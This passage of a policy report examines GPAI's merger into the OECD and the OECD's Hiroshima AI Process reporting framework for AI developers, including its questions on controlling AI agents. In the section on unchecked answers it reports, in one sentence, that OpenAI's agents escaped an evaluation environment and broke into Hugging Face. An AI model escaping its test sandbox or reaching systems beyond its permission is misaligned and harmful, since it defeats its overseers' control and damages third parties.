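In a September 2024 commentary, Brookings traced GPAI's troubles to its structure, funding and mission. Canada and France controlled the substantive work through their centres, so other members felt little ownership of it. Governments found it nearly impossible to fund that work because they would be giving money to another government's institute. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover.

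The most serious disagreement was over GPAI's mission. Many experts joined believing they would help make international AI policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that at the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should produce practical tools. The experts grew frustrated, and GPAI produced few useful outputs. Meanwhile, the OECD was producing practical material of its own, such as its definition of AI and its classification scheme.

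Brookings predicted that the merger would address all three problems by giving members more say, providing a steady income from OECD dues, and feeding GPAI's work directly into OECD recommendations. The commentary is useful but not detached. It praises the OECD's "proven track record" and includes no reply from the centres it blames. It also appeared two months before the new Plenary first met.

### The forecast against the record

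At the first Plenary, in November 2024, delegates received a draft plan of about 20 projects for 2025 but put off a decision because some OECD members objected to the process for adopting it and to the timetable, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024). The merger had given more governments a say over the work, as Brookings had hoped, and some of them used it to delay the plan.

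The Plenary then met in Paris in June and November 2025 and in June 2026. At the November meeting, the Secretariat presented its proposals for 2026, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

Ministers have met less reliably. In Belgrade they agreed to meet next in Bratislava, and Slovakia planned a summit there for 25 and 26 November 2025, with a "Bratislava Declaration" for ministers to adopt, according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit (Bratislava, 25-26 November 2025)* (2025). Slovakia held an AI forum on those dates, but Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, describes its three main events as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no declaration after Belgrade. Neither Slovakia nor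 GPAI seems to have explained publicly what happened to the plan.

The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than 14 months after Belgrade, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. The co-chairs issued a summary instead of a declaration (GPAI, 2026). Chairs can publish a summary without getting every government to agree on each sentence, so the change may suggest that consensus had become harder to reach, or it may only mean that ministers had little time because they were meeting alongside a much larger AI summit.

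No country appears to have left, and two have joined. *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), from Malta's Ministry for the Economy, announced the country's admission on 13 February 2026, and Saudi Arabia's entry the same month brought the total to 46 countries. Saudi Arabia is the odder choice, because applicants must show a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home as well as abroad, and it is an absolute monarchy that punishes political dissent. Existing members all had to agree, so they evidently read that condition generously. Ministers had promised in 2024 to focus on low- and middle-income countries, but neither newcomer is a poor country, and Senegal is still the only African member.

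The United States remains on GPAI's membership list and sent a delegate to Belgrade in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Its attitude since then is less clear. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). A year later, DigitalToday reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met South Korea's minister in New Delhi before the GPAI Council, but it did not report that he attended the Council. Because GPAI decides by consensus, the United States can block a text while remaining a member.

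Brookings was probably closest to right about funding. The Secretariat no longer depends on a hosting agreement that can lapse, and dues for non-OECD countries are still EUR 20,000. But it now depends on the OECD's core budget, so a cut in funding from the OECD's large contributors would affect GPAI too.

The merger's effect on outputs is harder to judge. Several of the priorities that ministers discussed in February 2026 continue existing OECD work, including its tracking of national AI policies and its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The AI Policy Toolkit, meant to help governments benefit from AI, is a better sign of an effect because GPAI is developing it with countries outside its own membership, though it is impossible to tell whether the OECD would have built it without the merger. The OECD (2026) scheduled a presentation of the toolkit for 2 June, at an event alongside its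 annual ministerial meeting.

Members have largely settled the old quarrel over the mission by dividing the work. The Secretariat leads on policy reports, and the centres run practical projects. The 2026 plan has nine of these projects, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, including mentoring for teams that want to expand responsible AI products and a project on AI for less widely used languages. In May 2026 the centres held their innovation workshop in Rio de Janeiro, the first time it had taken place outside their host cities, according to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026). The workshop was an associated project, a category that GPAI's own budget does not cover.

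## The Hiroshima reporting framework for AI developers

GPAI and the AI Principles mainly concern governments, but the OECD also deals directly with companies through the Hiroshima reporting framework. The framework is a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage the risks of their AI systems. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

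### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. That December, its digital ministers adopted a policy framework that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The code sets out 11 actions for developers, such as identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on what the system can and cannot do, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

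The G7 still had no way to tell whether companies that endorsed the code followed it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers committed to monitoring the code with the OECD's help. The OECD then drafted a questionnaire, supervised by G7 officials and advised by companies, universities and civil society. The *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) from Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, describes the OECD's work as "informed by leading AI developers".

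Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft framework between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the Italian presidency's summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included global technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. After the pilot, the OECD set out to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, shorten it where possible and build an online form.

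The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Thirteen developers had promised to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them filed reports that April, and Amazon followed in October. Staff in Sheehan's directorate work on the framework, but more senior officials presented it to the press. Cormann did so in the launch release, OECD (2025), and his deputy Yasushi Masaki did so a year later, when the OECD revised the questionnaire.

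### Filing a report

Any organisation that develops or deploys "advanced" AI may report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or a jurisdiction that adheres to the Recommendation on AI. The word "advanced" excludes almost no one, because the OECD explains it in nearly the same terms as its general definition of an AI system. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea was one of the first organisations to report.

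The OECD's original questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven themes: identifying risks; managing risks and keeping systems secure; public documentation; internal governance; labelling AI content; safety research; and benefits to society. The questions include when, "if at all", a company tests its systems in secure environments, and how users can know that they are dealing with AI. Another is a yes-or-no question about whether the company uses incident reports, its own or others', to identify risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all answered yes, but only Google used the comment box to explain its answer.

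A company fills in the form online and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat then checks that the company is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but does not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the company under a "HAIP Brand", which it says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

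Companies must report again at least every 12 months. The OECD may remove a company from the list if it misses that deadline or turns out to have acted against its report. Removal is the only penalty. The Secretariat does not investigate, so it would have to learn of misconduct from journalists, regulators or the company's staff.

### One question, two answers

The first question in the 2025 questionnaire is how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it scores its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe dangers. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches "High" capability or further develops one that reaches "Critical". The company also rates risks by likelihood and impact, sorts them into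 acceptable, treatable and unacceptable, and names eight areas that it pays particular attention to, including cyberattacks and privacy.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same evening, answers the question in one sentence, which refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. Anthropic answered most of the other questions the same way, which is why its report is 10 pages long and OpenAI's is 30.

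Readers who follow the reference will find that the two companies' approaches are quite similar. In the hub, Anthropic also promises additional safeguards when its models reach certain capability thresholds. But the two reports alone don't show this, and because Anthropic can change its website at any time, a reader in 2027 may not be able to tell what its answer was in 2025.

OpenAI's longer answer also does not state which test results would make a model "High", or whether the company has ever judged a risk unacceptable. Bogen and colleagues noticed a similar pattern among developers of large models, who have the most staff to write detailed answers but often rely on documents they have already published.

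### Who has reported

The OECD published a first batch of reports from 19 organisations in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. The reports vary widely in length. According to a table by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's has 60 pages and that of Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German consultancy, has nine. Another 35 reports appeared in October and November 2026, 31 of them on a single day. The OECD's public list shows the following.

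| Country | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, which probably explains the ten French reports. No organisation from Britain or Italy has reported in either year, although both countries belong to the G7 and Italy chaired it while the OECD was drafting the questionnaire.

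Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 have reported again, if the American entry that is now missing its name is Google's. The nine that have not include Amazon and SoftBank. All nine organisations' reports are more than a year old, which is grounds for removal from the HAIP Brand, but the OECD still lists them. Companies that renewed also left long gaps between reports. For almost 18 months, the newest reports on the site from OpenAI and Anthropic were from April 2025.

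Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, have never reported. Chinese developers cannot report, because China is outside all three groups of eligible jurisdictions. Mistral, the best-known French developer, was among more than 50 organisations that promised in May 2026 to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 of them had appeared on the list by 19 November, and Mistral was not one of them. The others may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

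### What the OECD found in the first reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), and the OECD summarised their findings in a post, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and described more advanced ways of evaluating them. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which the public does not see. Most organisations told users when AI was involved. Far fewer had adopted technical markers of AI content, such as watermarks, and the firms trying them out were mainly the larger ones.

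These findings describe what companies wrote about themselves. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but the reports show only that developers say they are doing so.

The analysis is more reliable on the reporting process, which the participants knew first-hand. Several found that writing a report improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives, who had to agree on one account of who was responsible for what. They wanted clearer guidance, a simpler form and separate questions for organisations with different roles.

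### Version 2.0

The OECD accepted much of this when it launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is meant especially for small and medium-sized firms. An organisation now states whether it develops models, builds applications on them or uses them, and the form marks the questions recommended for that role.

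The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 main questions, down from 39, but they come with more than 40 lettered follow-ups. Most questions now start with boxes to tick. On risk classification, for example, a company can tick that it keeps its own list of risk types, sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, follows an outside standard or consults outside experts. It must then explain in its own words where it sets the threshold for severe risks. The form is easier to start than the old one, but a large developer may not complete it any faster.

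Version 2.0 also covers AI agents, which the 2025 questionnaire did not mention. Companies can report whether they limit the tools an agent may use, let people interrupt it, and log its actions. Companies with no such controls yet can tick a box saying so. Another box covers risks from interactions between agents.

Microsoft helped write the new questions in an informal task force led by the OECD, according to IT Brief Australia, and Salesforce says it also contributed. These companies know better than most officials what a developer can realistically answer, but they also have an interest in questions that are comfortable to answer. There is no public record of which questions they proposed or resisted.

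The OECD plans a second analysis, based on reports that reached it by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

### What the framework could offer

Supporters hope that customers, researchers and governments will use the reports to compare developers. A hospital choosing between two suppliers of diagnostic software, for example, could look up how each one tests for errors and who can stop a release. The 2025 reports were poorly suited to such comparisons. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues read, 13 described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Few included figures such as error rates, and most did not distinguish current practices from plans.

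Tick boxes will make it easy to count the developers that use outside testers, for example, but will not show how good the testing is. One company could tick the box after hiring two consultants for a week, and another after giving a hundred specialists several months. Version 2.0 invites companies to name the metrics they use but does not require them to publish the results.

Participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports because they say it could penalise honesty. Their concern is valid as long as nobody checks the answers, since a company that admitted a weakness would rank below one that concealed it. But Bogen and colleagues observe that companies with better practices gain little from reporting if outsiders cannot tell them apart from the rest.

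The framework might also reduce duplicated paperwork. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, made this argument in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, published on the OECD's website in July 2026. She complains of a "patchwork of rules" whose differing definitions of risk and transparency create "compliance headaches". This is the part of the argument closest to Sheehan's case for compatible rules. Salesforce participates in the framework, sells AI agents in many countries and would gain from uniform requirements.

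For now, submitting a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with any other framework, as the OECD warns participants. A company subject to the EU AI Act must still do everything the Act requires in addition to filling in the questionnaire, though it can reuse material. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) found that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which suggests that much of the preparation overlaps. Version 2.0 includes an optional question about the staff time and money a company spends on compliance. If enough companies answer it, the OECD will have some evidence about a burden that has so far mostly been asserted.

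Countries without AI laws may have more to gain. Their officials can read the reports, including OpenAI's, free of charge, and could ask suppliers to file one before bidding for public contracts. Participants at an OECD session in New Delhi in February 2026 discussed how voluntary reporting could complement national policies, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. The G7 has gathered 57 countries into a Friends Group that supports the Hiroshima process, but Bogen and colleagues counted 13 of them, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, whose organisations were not eligible to report. Three of the 13 are EU members, for which the position is unclear.

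### Unchecked answers

Google showed early on that committing to the code does not guarantee following it. The code calls for public reports on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems, and Google was among the companies that committed to it. In spring 2025, however, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually give this information, as Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out. The card followed some weeks later, and Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager". The OECD published Google's first Hiroshima report the day after that article. Reporters had noticed the lapse by looking for a particular document, a kind of check the Secretariat does not do.

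The answers on secure testing are another example. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it tested models in environments meeting "high security standards", with restricted access and monitoring. This may have been accurate at the time, but readers could not judge from it whether the barriers would hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face.

Defenders can reply that the OECD never offered the reports as proof of safety, and that compulsory audits would drive away the small firms it is trying to attract. Bogen and colleagues propose the milder step of having companies state which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked, when, and what the auditor found. Version 2.0 has questions about independent testing of AI systems but none about independent checks of the report itself. Adding one would put little burden on a company without an auditor,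 which could answer "no".

The review by Bogen and colleagues also deserves some caution. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the review appeared, though it is still fairly critical of those companies' reports. The authors recruited their 110 survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. About half knew of the framework but not in any detail, and the wider public presumably knows much less.

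At the Paris summit Sara Hooker, then vice-president of research at the Canadian developer Cohere, questioned how "actionable" voluntary promises would be in the long term, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. She was interested in the OECD's effort because it standardised some of the questions. Cohere's own report appeared in October 2026.

### Incident reports and legal duties

The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, published in the same month as the Hiroshima questionnaire, deals with harm after it has happened. It gives governments 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as which AI system was involved, who was harmed and how serious the harm was. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of medicine, an incident report would record that case, whereas the chatbot's developer would use a Hiroshima report to describe its general procedure for handling such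 cases. Comparing the two could expose a procedure that sounds adequate but fails in practice. However, the incident framework is also voluntary, and it collects nothing until a government or another body builds a reporting system around it.

The EU and some American states have gone beyond voluntary disclosure. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with civil penalties for violations. New York has passed a similar law. For the largest developers, these duties matter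 more than anything in the Hiroshima questionnaire. But much of the EU documentation goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public, and the Californian law does not reach a French legal-software company or a Japanese telecoms operator, though companies of both kinds have published Hiroshima reports.
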